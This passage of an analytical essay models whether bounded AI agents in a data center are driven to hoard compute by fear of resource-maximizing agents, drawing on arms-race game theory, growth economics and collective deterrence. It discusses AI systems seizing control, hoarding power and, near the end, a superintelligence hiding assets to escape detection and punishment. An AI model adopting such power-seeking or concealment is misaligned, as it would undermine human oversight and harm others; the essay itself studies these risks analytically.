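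Suppose that *m* = 0.1 and *d* = 10, and that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 9.9. About 1 percent of agents have a cost below 0.1 and are maximizers. If only the maximizers accumulate, a bounded agent with a cost of 0.25 that restrains itself has a 1 percent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of about 0.10. Accumulating would give it an expected loss of about 0.15, which is its cost of 0.25 minus the advantage of 0.1 that it would almost always gain, so it restrains itself.

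An agent with a cost of 0.15 makes the same comparison and finds that accumulating has an expected loss of only about 0.05, so it accumulates, as does every agent with a cost up to 0.2. About 2 percent of the population is now accumulating, half of it out of fear. For the agent with a cost of 0.25, restraint now has an expected loss of about 0.20, while accumulating still has one of about 0.15. It starts accumulating because the frightened agents have added to a threat that was too small to change its choice when it came from the maximizers alone.

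If an agent thinks its rival will accumulate with probability *p*, it accumulates when *c* is at most (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*. With these numbers, each round of reasoning raises this threshold by 0.1 and leads about another 1 percent of the population to accumulate.

| Rounds of fear | Agents accumulate if their cost is at most | Share accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximizers only) | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% |
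| 2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 49 | 5.0 | 51% |
| 98 | 9.9 | 100% |

The agent least inclined to accumulate, with a cost of 9.9, would hold back unless it was about 99 percent sure its rival would accumulate. By the last round it is certain of this, so it accumulates too, even though the share of maximizers has stayed at 1 percent.

The rounds are steps in an argument, not events in the data center. Each agent can work through them alone before it acts or sees another agent hoard anything. When two agents then meet, the chance that both are bounded is about 98 percent, but they accumulate against each other anyway. Bounded agents lose 5 units each on average by accumulating. If they had all restrained themselves, each would have had an expected loss of about 0.1 units from the occasional maximizer.

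Schelling's reasoning applies beyond weapons. Baliga and Sjöström compare the arms race they model to a bank run, in which a depositor who doesn't need cash withdraws it because a few others may need theirs and everyone else is making the same calculation. Data center tenants who fear a shortage of compute next month are in much the same position.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Let *F*(*c*) be the fraction of agents whose cost is no higher than *c*. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* is that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every cost in the population. Roughly, there must always be enough agents with lower costs to frighten the next one into accumulating. They prove that if the condition holds, the only equilibrium is for every agent to accumulate, for any *m* greater than zero, however small. If the condition fails at some cost, then for small enough *m* there is an equilibrium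 in which some agents don't accumulate.

If the contagion stopped partway, agents with costs below some cutoff *c* would accumulate and those above it would restrain themselves. An agent exactly at the cutoff would be indifferent, so its cost *c* would equal *F*(*c*)*d* + (1 − *F*(*c*))*m*. But under the multiplier condition the first term is at least as large as *c*, and the second term is positive. The agent would therefore strictly prefer to accumulate, so the contagion can't stop there. Baliga and Sjöström show that it can't stop partway even if the two players have different cutoffs.

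An even spread of costs satisfies the condition whenever the highest cost is below *d*, so the share of maximizers can shrink almost to nothing. If *m* is 0.001 in the example instead of 0.1, only about one agent in ten thousand is a maximizer. The reasoning then takes about 460 rounds instead of 98, but everyone still accumulates. If *m* is exactly zero, however, universal restraint is an equilibrium again.

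This gives offensive realists an argument that survives Brooks's objection, since the agents in this model weigh every probability correctly and all accumulate anyway. The chance of meeting a maximizer stays at 1 percent, but a bounded agent cares about the chance of meeting an accumulator, which rises to 100 percent. Jervis thought spirals of armament occurred partly because the actors failed to understand them, but in this model the fear spreads to every agent because they all understand their situation perfectly.

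The most important of the result's several assumptions is that bounded agents form a continuous range. If every bounded agent instead had a cost of 5, each would accumulate only if it thought the chance of meeting an accumulator was at least 49 percent. One maximizer in a hundred makes that chance only 1 percent, and there are no agents with lower thresholds to start accumulating and raise it, so restraint survives. Baliga and Sjöström make this point about Kydd's model, which has one type of security seeker and one type of greedy state. The same reasoning about a single agent, applied to different populations, therefore leads to both the view that restraint holds up to a threshold and the view that a tiny share of maximizers can destroy it.

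The theorem also requires that an agent can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. Baliga and Sjöström find this reasonable for states, whose leaders have their own priorities and whose access to, say, nuclear material depends on chance local circumstances. It is less reasonable for AI agents, many of which may be copies of one model. A copy that finds itself relaxed has some reason to think its neighbors are relaxed too. Even so, this might not preserve restraint. Baliga and Sjöström cite other work in which strong resemblance between players also leaves only one equilibrium.

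Both agents' costs must also be private. In the example, if one agent's cost were public and above 0.2, it and any bounded rival could both restrain themselves. Every agent must also prefer accumulating to being exploited, which holds if the highest cost is below *d*. The catalogue agent might not fit this assumption, because stockpiling might be more trouble to it than finishing its work late.

Finally, everyone must hold the same belief about the distribution of costs, know that the others hold it, and trust them to reason correctly. If all agents stopped reasoning after ten rounds, only about 11 percent would accumulate. The shared belief doesn't have to be accurate. Even if all hundred agents were bounded, a shared belief that one was a maximizer would set off the same reasoning.

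The historical evidence for contagion is thin. Baliga and Sjöström mention the mistrust between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the arms race between India and Pakistan, in which each side has described its weapons as defensive. These cases suggest that fear can drive an arms race between states that don't want one. They can't show that the fear came from a chain of ever more relaxed types, because each case involved only two states and nobody observed the other types those states might have been. Low trust and heavy losses from being exploited would also explain these races. Baliga and Sjöström don't think an arms race is inevitable, and they show that even talk alone can almost always prevent one if maximizers are rare enough.

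### Philosophers' models of Hobbes's war

Philosophers have built models to test whether Hobbes's conclusion follows from his premises. They disagree about what is needed besides a few dominators to make everyone fight.

In *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), Hun Chung shows how universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer to cooperate, because nobody knows what type of person he is facing. His model has two types, moderates and dominators. As Schaefer and Sohn explain in *Unravelling into war* (2021), war is the only equilibrium in this model if dominators are fairly numerous or, even when they are few, if people value their own lives extremely highly.

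In Chung's second case, the trust threshold approaches 1 because the loss from exploitation has no limit. This differs from contagion. The moderates in Chung's model are all alike, and the possible loss is so great that each responds directly to the threat from the dominators.

Schaefer and Sohn object that nobody places an infinite value on life. A person who did would refuse any act of kindness that carried the slightest risk, which is hard to reconcile with Chung's aim of explaining the war without assuming that people are selfish. Hobbes calls death the greatest of evils, but he also writes that the pains of life can be so bad that people count death as a good. If people place a finite value on life, Chung's argument needs a definite minimum share of dominators, though that share may be small.

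Bounded AI agents seem even less suited to Chung's second case. An agent whose utility runs from zero, when it has no resources, up to a fixed ceiling can lose at most that whole range. Its loss from being exploited can therefore be a hundred times the benefit of mutual restraint only if that benefit is less than a hundredth of the range. The benefit might be that small if storing spare compute uses almost no resources, but this doesn't follow from the agent's wish to keep running.

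In *War or peace?*, Vanderschraaf (2006) models people who learn from experience, because he thinks people in a state of nature could hardly know enough about one another to reason through a long chain of expectations. The people in his model meet repeatedly and adjust their behavior to what happens to them. Their preferences vary, even among moderates, and none of them has to know what the others want or whether they are rational. Depending on the initial conditions, some of the populations he presents settle into peace and others into war. Even a small percentage of dominators is liable to lead to war, because the moderates gradually come to imitate them.

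In Vanderschraaf's mechanism, caution spreads from agents that met the maximizer to agents that met only its victims. Suppose a maximizer in the data center exploits the catalogue agent on Monday. On Tuesday the catalogue agent stockpiles compute before it deals with the payroll agent. The payroll agent has never met the maximizer, but after this bad experience it takes more care on Wednesday. Unlike the reasoning in Baliga and Sjöström's model, this process takes time, and somebody could observe it happening.

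Schaefer and Sohn report a stronger version of the result, in which peace is stable without dominators but any proportion of them, however small, destabilizes it. They prefer proofs to simulations because a simulation shows only what happened in the cases someone ran, and its outcome may depend on how the population started. Vanderschraaf, by contrast, objects that the proofs assume knowledge nobody would have. His objection applies more strongly to strangers than to AI agents that can read one another's documentation. Even so, the agents in the data center are probably more like his players than like those in a theorem that requires 98 rounds of reasoning about what others expect.

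Schaefer and Sohn's own model is again based on pure reasoning. Two agents that both restrain themselves get $2 each, and two that both accumulate get $1 each. If only one accumulates, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that cared only about money would accumulate, but most agents in the model also dislike inequality. Such an agent's utility is its own money minus α times the gap between the two amounts. Schaefer and Sohn call α modesty. It varies from agent to agent, and each agent knows only its own.

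An agent that accumulates alone gets 3 − 3α, which is less than 2 only if α is above 1/3. Agents with a lower α accumulate whatever they expect their rival to do, and Schaefer and Sohn call them *unconditional defectors*. An agent with a higher α restrains itself if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is at least (1 + 3α)/(6α). This threshold is 83 percent for an agent with α = 0.5 and 67 percent for one with α = 1.

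Suppose α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. One agent in six is an unconditional defector, so at most 83 percent of agents can be expected to restrain themselves. That isn't enough to persuade agents with α below 0.5 to do so, and without them the maximum falls to 62.5 percent. Even the most modest agents need 67 percent, so nobody restrains themselves. If the agents could see one another's α, both members of a pair could restrain themselves in 69 percent of encounters, but uncertainty about types reduces that to zero.

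Schaefer and Sohn prove the same result for any positive share of unconditional defectors, even one far smaller than one in six, if α is spread evenly from just below 1/3 to 1. They compare this unravelling of trust to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which a few bad cars lower the price buyers will pay, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average quality falls.

Schaefer and Sohn say that the unravelling requires people who are not too altruistic, and their example meets this condition only narrowly. If α ran from 0.32 to 2 instead of from 0.32 to 1, slightly under 1 percent of agents would be unconditional defectors, and fear of them would lead only about another half percent to accumulate. Nearly everyone else could still restrain themselves.

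Schaefer and Sohn regard it as a virtue of their model that war doesn't require dominators, which they define as agents with a negative α who enjoy being ahead. The war still requires unconditional defectors, as they acknowledge, and one of these could have an α of exactly zero, caring only about its own money and always preferring more of it. Such an agent is a maximizer, although Schaefer and Sohn class it among the modest types. Their result therefore shows that a population can collapse into war without anyone who wants to dominate, so a population of AI agents could collapse even if nobody built one that enjoys subduing others. The result doesn't show that a population of bounded agents would collapse if everyone knew that it contained no maximizers.

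The bounded agents in the data center also restrain themselves for a different reason than Schaefer and Sohn's modest people do. The agents have no use for more compute, whereas a modest person would like more money but dislikes having more than a neighbor. But Schaefer and Sohn point out that the argument works for many kinds of preferences, as long as agents maximize expected utility and prefer to accumulate when they are sure their rival will. The thresholds must also be distributed so that, at every level of trust, enough agents find that level too low to hold back.

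### A conjecture about several advanced AI systems

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) presents a version of this view for AI. Its proved results concern one artificial general intelligence and one human authority. They depend on the AI's *confrontation incentive*, the utility it expects from seizing control minus the utility it expects from continuing to cooperate. Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several such systems has an incentive of zero or more, the whole group could become unstable. The first to seize power might force the others, human or machine, to react even if they would all have preferred peace. Two misaligned systems might also race to confront humans first.

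Saklakov offers no proof of the conjecture and leaves the analysis of several agents to future work. The conjecture could mean only that the sole equilibrium will involve some conflict, which is hardly surprising if one of the parties gains by starting a fight. It could also mean that the conflict will spread to everyone, a more worrying claim that can't be true without further conditions. If all the bounded agents have a cost of 5 and each meets one rival at random, they can still restrain themselves when one agent in a hundred is a maximizer.

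But an AI system capable of seizing power could threaten all the others at once, rather than being paired with one at random. However small the share of maximizers, every bounded agent would then face one, and would accumulate if doing so gave it any real protection. Everyone might then end up accumulating, as Saklakov fears, because they all faced the same aggressor, even if fear never spread from one agent to another.

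## The view that maximizers win by growing faster

A maximizer could end up with most of the data center without attacking or frightening anyone. Suppose it trades honestly and reinvests everything it earns, while the ninety-nine other agents spend part of their earnings on payrolls and catalogues. Its share of the resources then rises every period. If so, bounded agents, regardless of their level of trust, have to accumulate too or become irrelevant.

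### Why selection might favor maximizers

The AI safety researcher who writes as plex made the strongest recent case for this view in 2025, in written comments and the published conversation they led to with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Plex starts from the claim that power-seeking patterns of behavior tend to gain power. A capable agent steers events toward what it wants, and it can also put itself in a better position to influence later events, so small advantages compound.

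Whatever an agent spends on its other values slows this process down. Plex argued that if the starship Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which look after the humans on board, competed for power, those that spent less on their humans would eventually outcompete those that spent more. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only lead each Mind to look for the way of complying that used the fewest resources. For the payroll agent, the payroll takes the place of the humans on board. Plex allowed one exception, in which a group of powerful agents jointly protects certain values and punishes defectors. Tang granted that maximizers win by default but was more hopeful about building such a group. Plex also doubted that bounded agents would stay bounded, but the growth argument works even if they do.

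Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, since developers copy and modify the ones that do well. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agents never to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents may seldom break the law, but they can do so whenever it would benefit them, so on average they do better and others copy them.

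This supports plex's conclusion less directly than it seems to. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own information, often to others' detriment, whether or not it intends to. A bounded payroll agent that thousands of firms install spreads widely, even though it seeks no more than its payroll requires. One of Hendrycks's examples is Chrome, which selection favored over Internet Explorer largely because it worked better for users. Whether selection favors maximizers among AI agents depends on what their owners reward. Plex expects unbounded systems to earn their owners more, and Tang expects the opposite.

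### How long it takes

Suppose each of the hundred agents starts with one unit of resources, so that the maximizer holds 1 percent of the total. All of them earn a return of 10 percent a period. The maximizer reinvests all of it and grows by 10 percent, while the others spend half on their work and grow by 5 percent. If *s* is the maximizer's starting share and *g* and *h* are the two growth rates, it draws level with all the others combined after

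*n* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

periods, which comes to about 99 here. The next table keeps the others at 5 percent and varies the maximizer's growth rate and starting share.

| Maximizer's growth per period | Periods to draw level from a 1% share | Periods from a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 972 |
| 7% | 244 | 488 |
| 10% | 99 | 198 |
| 15% | 51 | 101 |
| 20% | 34 | 69 |

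The starting share makes little difference, since a maximizer that starts with a hundredth as much takes only about twice as long to draw level. The gap in growth rates matters much more, and a small gap can take so long to have an effect that it hardly matters. If the bounded agents spent only 1 percent of their return on their work, they would grow by 9.9 percent per period, and the maximizer would need about 5,000 periods to catch up. That is 5,000 years if a period is a year, but less than fourteen years if it is a day. Hendrycks stresses that selection depends on the number of generations, and AI systems may go through many generations in the time humans take to go through one.

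The change is also hard to see early on. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait. If maximizers stay maximizers and bounded agents stay bounded, it reduces in this example to

Δ*s* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*g* − *h*) / (1 + average growth rate),

where Δ*s* is the change in the maximizer's share in one period and the average weights each agent by its holdings. The share rises by about 0.05 percentage points in the first period and by more than a full point per period around the halfway mark. After 25 periods it is still only 3 percent, and after 50 it is 9 percent.

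By the time the maximizer catches up, each bounded agent has grown from one unit to about 125. The bounded agents hold a smaller share of a much larger economy, but if one unit was enough for each agent's work at the start, each now has about 125 times what that work requires.

The outcome is very different if total resources are fixed at 100 units, because the maximizer can then grow only at the others' expense. If it still grows 10 percent a period, it takes only a tenth of a unit from them in the first period, but it holds half of everything after about 41 periods and would have the rest by period 49. A bounded agent that needs at least half a unit starts to go short around period 41. The growth argument is most alarming in this case but also hardest to justify, because the maximizer can no longer grow by producing more and needs others to sell it units or let it take them.

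### Whether faster growth lasts

A constant gap in growth rates is a strong assumption even when the total can grow. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell explains why growing fortunes have tended to slow their own growth. Capital needs labor to be useful, so a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less, and wages rose. A maximizer that depended on human workers, or on bounded agents with skills it lacked, would face the same problem, because it would have to pay them more as it grew.

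Trammell expects advanced AI and robotics to remove this brake, because robots that can do all the work stay useful however many there are. Without heavy taxes on capital or shocks such as large wars, nearly everything would eventually belong to the wealthy people who save most and invest for the long run, or to their heirs. This is close to plex's conclusion, but Trammell's account only requires someone to keep saving more than everyone else, even if nobody wants unlimited wealth.

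Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a similar result for an economy with a fixed set of households that cannot borrow. They confirmed Frank Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient household comes to own all the capital, and showed that this happens after a finite time. A bounded agent with a distant goal could be more patient than a maximizer, and so could be the one that ends up with everything. The result may not hold if the population keeps growing. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new agents enter with nothing and find that, depending on conditions, less patient agents may keep some of the capital in the long run. This case is more relevant to AI agents because developers release new ones all the time.

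An economy's growth rate might also depend on its size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which AI provides the labor, so output can buy more labor and growth keeps speeding up. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one, and an early lead widens by itself. But economies that trade with one another grow roughly as one, so a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest if they trade together. By the same reasoning, a maximizer with 1 percent of the resources would fall further behind ninety-nine bounded agents that traded with one another and kept investing. They could also copy its inventions, since catching up is easier than discovering things first. Forethought considers this diffusion of technology the most serious obstacle to one country's dominance. A reply to the paper argues that leaks would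 be far rarer once only AI systems knew the important secrets, so even a small nation with a long enough head start could win if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

Forethought also describes how a very small share could become a majority. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, about 0.25 percent of the world's total, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month for nine months, it reaches $512 trillion. This calculation leaves the rest of the world's capital unchanged during those months. Forethought originally bet against such fast doubling soon after human-level AI, estimating that a doubling would take about a year, but later called the scenario more plausible because AI might improve a great deal before the race began. The head start matters more in this scenario than maximizing does,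 and a bounded agent with the same head start could grow just as fast.

### Copying the maximizer

If the maximizer's only advantage is that it reinvests, bounded agents can reinvest too. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered almost the same division of resources, in which an AI whose goals humans don't share controls 1 percent and humans control 99 percent. If the humans form ninety-nine groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each using the AI's strategy for gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99 percent of the total.

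Bounded agents could come close to this without neglecting their work. Suppose the ninety-nine again spend half of their return in the first period, 4.95 units in all, but their needs are fixed, so their spending never rises. They reinvest the rest at 10 percent. Their growth starts at 5 percent and approaches 10 as their needs become a smaller part of their income. The maximizer's share rises from 1 percent toward a limit of just under 2 percent. It overtook them in the earlier example only because their spending grew in proportion to their wealth. A ceiling on an agent's needs is an advantage here, provided that the agent keeps saving once those needs are met.

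But such an agent is now accumulating. By period 99, each of the ninety-nine would hold more than 6,000 units, though its work would use only a twentieth of a unit per period. Bounded agents can prevent the predicted outcome, in which maximizers own nearly everything, by copying the maximizer's saving, but they have to accumulate to do so. They may not mind much, since they have no use for the surplus they save, but the data center would be full of agents hoarding compute.

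Some strategies are also harder to copy than saving. Hendrycks's law-abiding agent can save as much as its unscrupulous rival, but it can't commit fraud and remain law-abiding. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a more extreme case, "locusts" that value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. No agent that wanted those resources for something else would imitate them. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would agree to a slower race that wasted less, but a locust would have no reason to.

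The utility of the maximizer in the data center is the amount of resources it holds, so it would avoid waste that left it with less in the end. But it has no scruples, and unlike agents with work to do, it can put off spending its resources forever.

### The cost of staying safe

A bounded agent needs only enough resources for its goal and a reserve to protect them, not an equal share of the world. Whether a rival's growth forces the agent to accumulate more therefore depends on how much larger that reserve must be as the rival grows.

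If defense has to grow in proportion to the threat, a defender's advantage delays the need to accumulate but doesn't remove it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, cite an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Under that rule, a bounded agent that keeps 2 units for protection is safe until a rival can spend 6 units on attacking it. If the rival starts with 1 unit to spend and that amount grows by 10 percent a period, it reaches 6 units in about 19 periods. After that, the bounded agent's reserve has to grow by 10 percent a period too.

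Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defense need not work this way. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender search independently for flaws in the defender's software, and the attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found. If there are *N* flaws and the two sides put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them respectively, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to have

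*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws in all, the attacker gets 0.9 on average if each side finds one and 2.5 if each finds five. If each finds all ten, it gets none. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender that has found every flaw is safe even from an attacker with a thousand times its budget, because there is nothing left to find.

Their model of an invasion has a similar limit. A defender guards ten points along a border, no more than one unit of troops can usefully attack at any point, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. Five units, split evenly across the ten points, can therefore hold off an army of any size. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *defensive saturation*. Where it applies, a bounded agent still has to accumulate a reserve, but only up to a fixed size, after which it can ignore how large the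 maximizer becomes.

How often it applies is much less certain. The software model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but real software changes constantly, so the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conditions for saturation probably don't hold for missile defense but may hold for defense against swarms of drones. They also expect AI to increase the number of flaws that both sides can find, which could help attackers for a while before it helps defenders. A bounded agent might therefore be in the most danger partway through this process, when its defense would have been adequate against a smaller rival but is not yet complete.

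Easier attack doesn't always make defense more burdensome, either. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal deters attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy arming and any wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. If the same holds for AI agents, a growing maximizer puts the most pressure on bounded agents to accumulate when they can still protect themselves but need a large reserve to do so.

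### When trade turns into a threat

If the maximizer grows by making new things and trading them, its growth need not harm anyone. A payroll agent sells it spare compute to help pay for the payroll, and can stop when it has none to spare. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the outcome is efficient even when one household owns all the capital, meaning that no change could benefit one household without harming another. The less patient households end up without capital because they preferred to consume earlier.

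In a pool of fixed size, peaceful trade has a limit. If each of the ninety-nine bounded agents holds one unit and needs half of it, it will sell the other half for almost anything useful, and the maximizer can go from 1 unit to 50.5 without harming anyone. After that, none of them will sell more, so a maximizer that wants to keep growing must use force or fraud. By then it holds slightly more than half of the resources, so the bounded agents may regret selling their surplus, even though every sale was voluntary.

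Trade can also harm agents that sell nothing. Suppose the hundred agents' wealth grows as in the first example, at 10 and 5 percent, but the data center's supply of electricity stays fixed. Each agent bids the same fraction of its wealth and gets electricity in proportion to its bid. The bounded agents need 60 percent of the supply between them. After about 90 periods the maximizer outbids them for part of what they need, even though each is about 80 times as rich as at the start. Doubling the fraction of their wealth that they bid delays this by only 15 periods. The maximizer can now stop the payroll agent from running, though it has attacked nobody and broken no agreement.

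The growth argument is strongest for needs like this, where how much an agent can buy depends on its share of total wealth. To keep its electricity, the payroll agent has to grow about as fast as the maximizer, even if it trusts every other agent in the building. A long-term contract would free it from having to keep up only if someone could still make the supplier honor the contract once the maximizer could afford to offer far more.

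## The view that a bounded majority can contain the maximizers

A long-term contract for electricity protects the payroll agent only if someone can make the supplier honor it. No single bounded agent could enforce the contract against a rival that keeps growing, but ninety-nine together might. If they can share the work of defending one another and punishing attacks, none has to match the maximizer alone. The payroll agent could then pay a small levy and otherwise hold only what its payroll requires.

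### Tang's case for bounded agents

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the notes for a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang compared bounded AI systems to the *kami* of Shinto tradition, the spirits of particular rivers, forests or trees. A river's kami has no ambition to manage the forest. Designers would have to limit AI systems with resource caps, shutdown timers and pacts against expansion, since Tang does not assume the systems would be so modest by nature. A system would need fresh democratic approval to take on anything new. The systems would also agree on rules for dealing with one another and leave each problem to the most local system able to solve it.

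One reader objected that this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any group of AI systems that dropped its limits would gain a huge advantage. Tang accepted this for environments where attacking is easier than defending, but argued that where defending is easier, bounded and cooperative strategies become evolutionarily stable, meaning that a different strategy adopted by a few agents can't spread. Tang therefore wants people to deliberately develop defensive technology, so that defending becomes easier than attacking.

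In the conversation with plex, Tang said that the problem would be almost trivial in a world where defense dominates. For the present world, Tang proposed starting with communities that can already defend themselves easily, then having the larger players extend the rules to areas where attack is easier. Tang thought they differed over how many of the main players must keep the rules to police the rest. Plex agreed that one large defector could be enough to make the whole effort fail.

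A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose stopping one unit of attack takes *k* units of defense, the agents that keep the rules hold a fraction *x* of all resources, and everyone else attacks together with everything they have. The rule-keepers can hold out if *x* ≥ *k*(1 − *x*), or

*x* ≥ *k*/(1 + *k*).

Under the old three-to-one rule for attackers, *k* is one third and the rule-keepers need only a quarter of all resources. They need half if *k* = 1 and three quarters if *k* = 3. So in this model, even when attack has a three-to-one advantage, plex is right about a single large defector only if that defector holds more than a quarter of all resources. But defenders in the model see the attack coming and commit everything they own, so real coalitions would need more.

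Plex also objected that agents fall on a spectrum from keeping the rules to breaking them, and that hiding one's own place on it is much easier than discovering someone else's. Resource caps also encourage the minimal compliance that plex expected of the starship Minds. For example, an agent capped at 20 units might have a second agent hold the next 20.

Tang cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out Freon and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent for collective restraint. Tang said that industry had no perfect substitutes ready and that the treaty's deadline made companies invest in developing them. Plex replied that the substitutes were reasonably good and cheap, and that nobody has yet held back a technology as valuable as advanced AI. The treaty shows that a large group can enforce a limit on itself, but the gain from breaking that limit was small compared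 with the value of advanced AI.

### What small contributions can buy

Suppose each of the hundred agents in the data center holds 10 units, and the maximizer can put all of its 10 into an attack. If one unit of defense stops one unit of attack, the other ninety-nine need 10 units between them, or about 0.1 each. If each prepared to meet the attack alone, each would need a reserve of 10 units, or 990 in all. With pooling, each agent gives up about 1 percent of its holdings instead of having to double them.

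| Maximizer's resources | Defense needed per unit of attack | Each agent's contribution if all 99 pay | If only 50 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 (1%) | 0.2 (2%) |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 (3%) | 0.6 (6%) |
| 100 | 3 | 3.0 (30%) | 6.0 (60%) |
| 200 | 3 | 6.1 (61%) | 12.0 (more than it has) |
| 400 | 3 | 12.1 (more than it has) | 24.0 (more than it has) |

The arrangement takes few resources while the maximizer is small and fails once it has grown enough. If it takes three units of defense to stop one unit of attack, the ninety-nine could stop a maximizer with 330 units, a quarter of all resources, but only by using everything they own. If each needs half of its units for its work, the limit falls to 165 units, or about 14 percent of the total. A majority that wants to contain a fast-growing maximizer therefore has to act early, when the maximizer may still have done nothing wrong.

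Even a small maximizer can defeat the pool if the defenders can't move their pooled resources to the agent under attack. Ten units spread evenly over ninety-nine agents give each about a tenth of a unit against an attack of 10, and guarding every agent fully in place again takes 990 units. Knowledge is much easier to pool than guards. If all the agents run the same software and one finds a flaw, the other ninety-eight can install the same repair.

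They also have to install the defense in time. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, bases its models on how long an attack and a defense each take to develop and how far the defender lags behind. If an attack takes ten days and the defense takes six, a defender that starts up to four days late is still safe. Sharing helps the slowest agents most, because they only have to receive the defense.

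*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* is less optimistic, because defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can break it, and an attacker may need to win in only one domain, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or physical infrastructure. If defenders have an independent 90 percent chance of holding each of those three, they have only a 73 percent chance of holding them all. For agents that share a data center, the weak domain could be something as ordinary as the billing system.

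### The attacker's dilemma

A majority that can't block every attack may still be able to make attacking a bad bet. Naci Cankaya, who works on AI hardware governance, argued in 2026 that a world with many centers of power can be stable without a single autocratic enforcer if would-be attackers face a dilemma of their own. Let *p* be the chance that others detect an attack and stop the attacker from profiting, *L* the penalty they then impose, and *G* the gain if they detect nothing. Attack fails to pay when

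*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of being detected, the attack gains 8 on average, and the penalty for detection must exceed 40 to outweigh that. The penalty must exceed 10 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and 990 if it is 1 percent.

The chance of detection may be higher than it looks, because many attacks take several steps and the defenders need to notice only one. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma in 2009. If each of five steps carries an independent 20 percent chance of detection, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 67 percent, and a penalty of 5 is enough. Cankaya also counts on insiders to expose a conspiracy, but a maximizer that works only with loyal copies of itself wouldn't have that weakness.

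The threat of a large enough loss will deter a maximizer, because an agent that always wants more also values every unit it already holds.

The size of the possible penalty depends on how much the maximizer has. If the majority can confiscate everything it owns, the maximizer stays peaceful when *p* times its holdings is greater than (1 − *p*) times the gain from attacking. With *p* = 0.2, this threat deters only attacks that would increase its holdings by less than a quarter. A maximizer with 10 units would still risk them all to win 10 more. If it expected to reach 100 units by honest trade, however, it would hold back, because confiscation and a permanent ban would take away that future too. A growing maximizer thus has more reason to keep the peace than a stagnant one, at least until it grows too strong to punish. Tang's resource caps weaken this deterrent, because an agent that can never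 own more than 20 units can never lose more than 20 to confiscation.

The majority must also punish the right agent. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) points out that an attacker discounts the penalty by the probability that its victims correctly identify it. If the agents in the data center detect 20 percent of attacks but identify the attacker in only half of those, the chance of punishment is 10 percent and the penalty must exceed 90. If there are two maximizers and one becomes more aggressive, the victims blame it for more of the attacks they detect and suspect the other less, so the other can attack more safely. Adding a second maximizer may therefore weaken deterrence by more than the increase in number alone would.

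### An attacker that can hide

A commenter replied to Cankaya that the argument fails for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The argument depends on the victims surviving the attack, being able to punish the attacker, and being able to watch the limited area where all this happens. The commenter expected a superintelligence to first move some of its assets out of sight, perhaps underground or into space. There it would build up faster and faster, and might strike as soon as it had a new weapon. It would care little about retaliation that couldn't destroy it or its backups.

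Hiding lowers *p* in the inequality, and backups lower *L*. If both are near zero, even a tiny gain makes an attack worthwhile. The commenter conceded that the argument might hold for a while among less capable systems, or for longer if everyone agreed not to build a superintelligence.

A common answer to such scenarios is that the other agents would also have advanced AI, and far more resources for defense. That helps against an attack today, but less against one after a long period of hidden growth. If the maximizer hid one unit that grew by 10 percent a period, it would exceed a fixed pool of 10 units in period 25. The strength of this objection depends on whether the growth can stay secret. It is weak if the growth draws on the data center's metered electricity, which would show up on the bill. It is much stronger for a system with its own power and factories.

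### Who pays for the policing

Even when collective defense takes few resources, each agent would prefer the others to contribute them. Suppose the maximizer will take 5 units from each bounded agent over the coming year unless at least 50 of the 99 contribute 0.2 units each. Every agent would give up 0.2 units to save 5, but its contribution makes a difference only if exactly 49 others contribute. Otherwise the defense fails or succeeds regardless of what the agent does, and it is better off keeping its 0.2 units.

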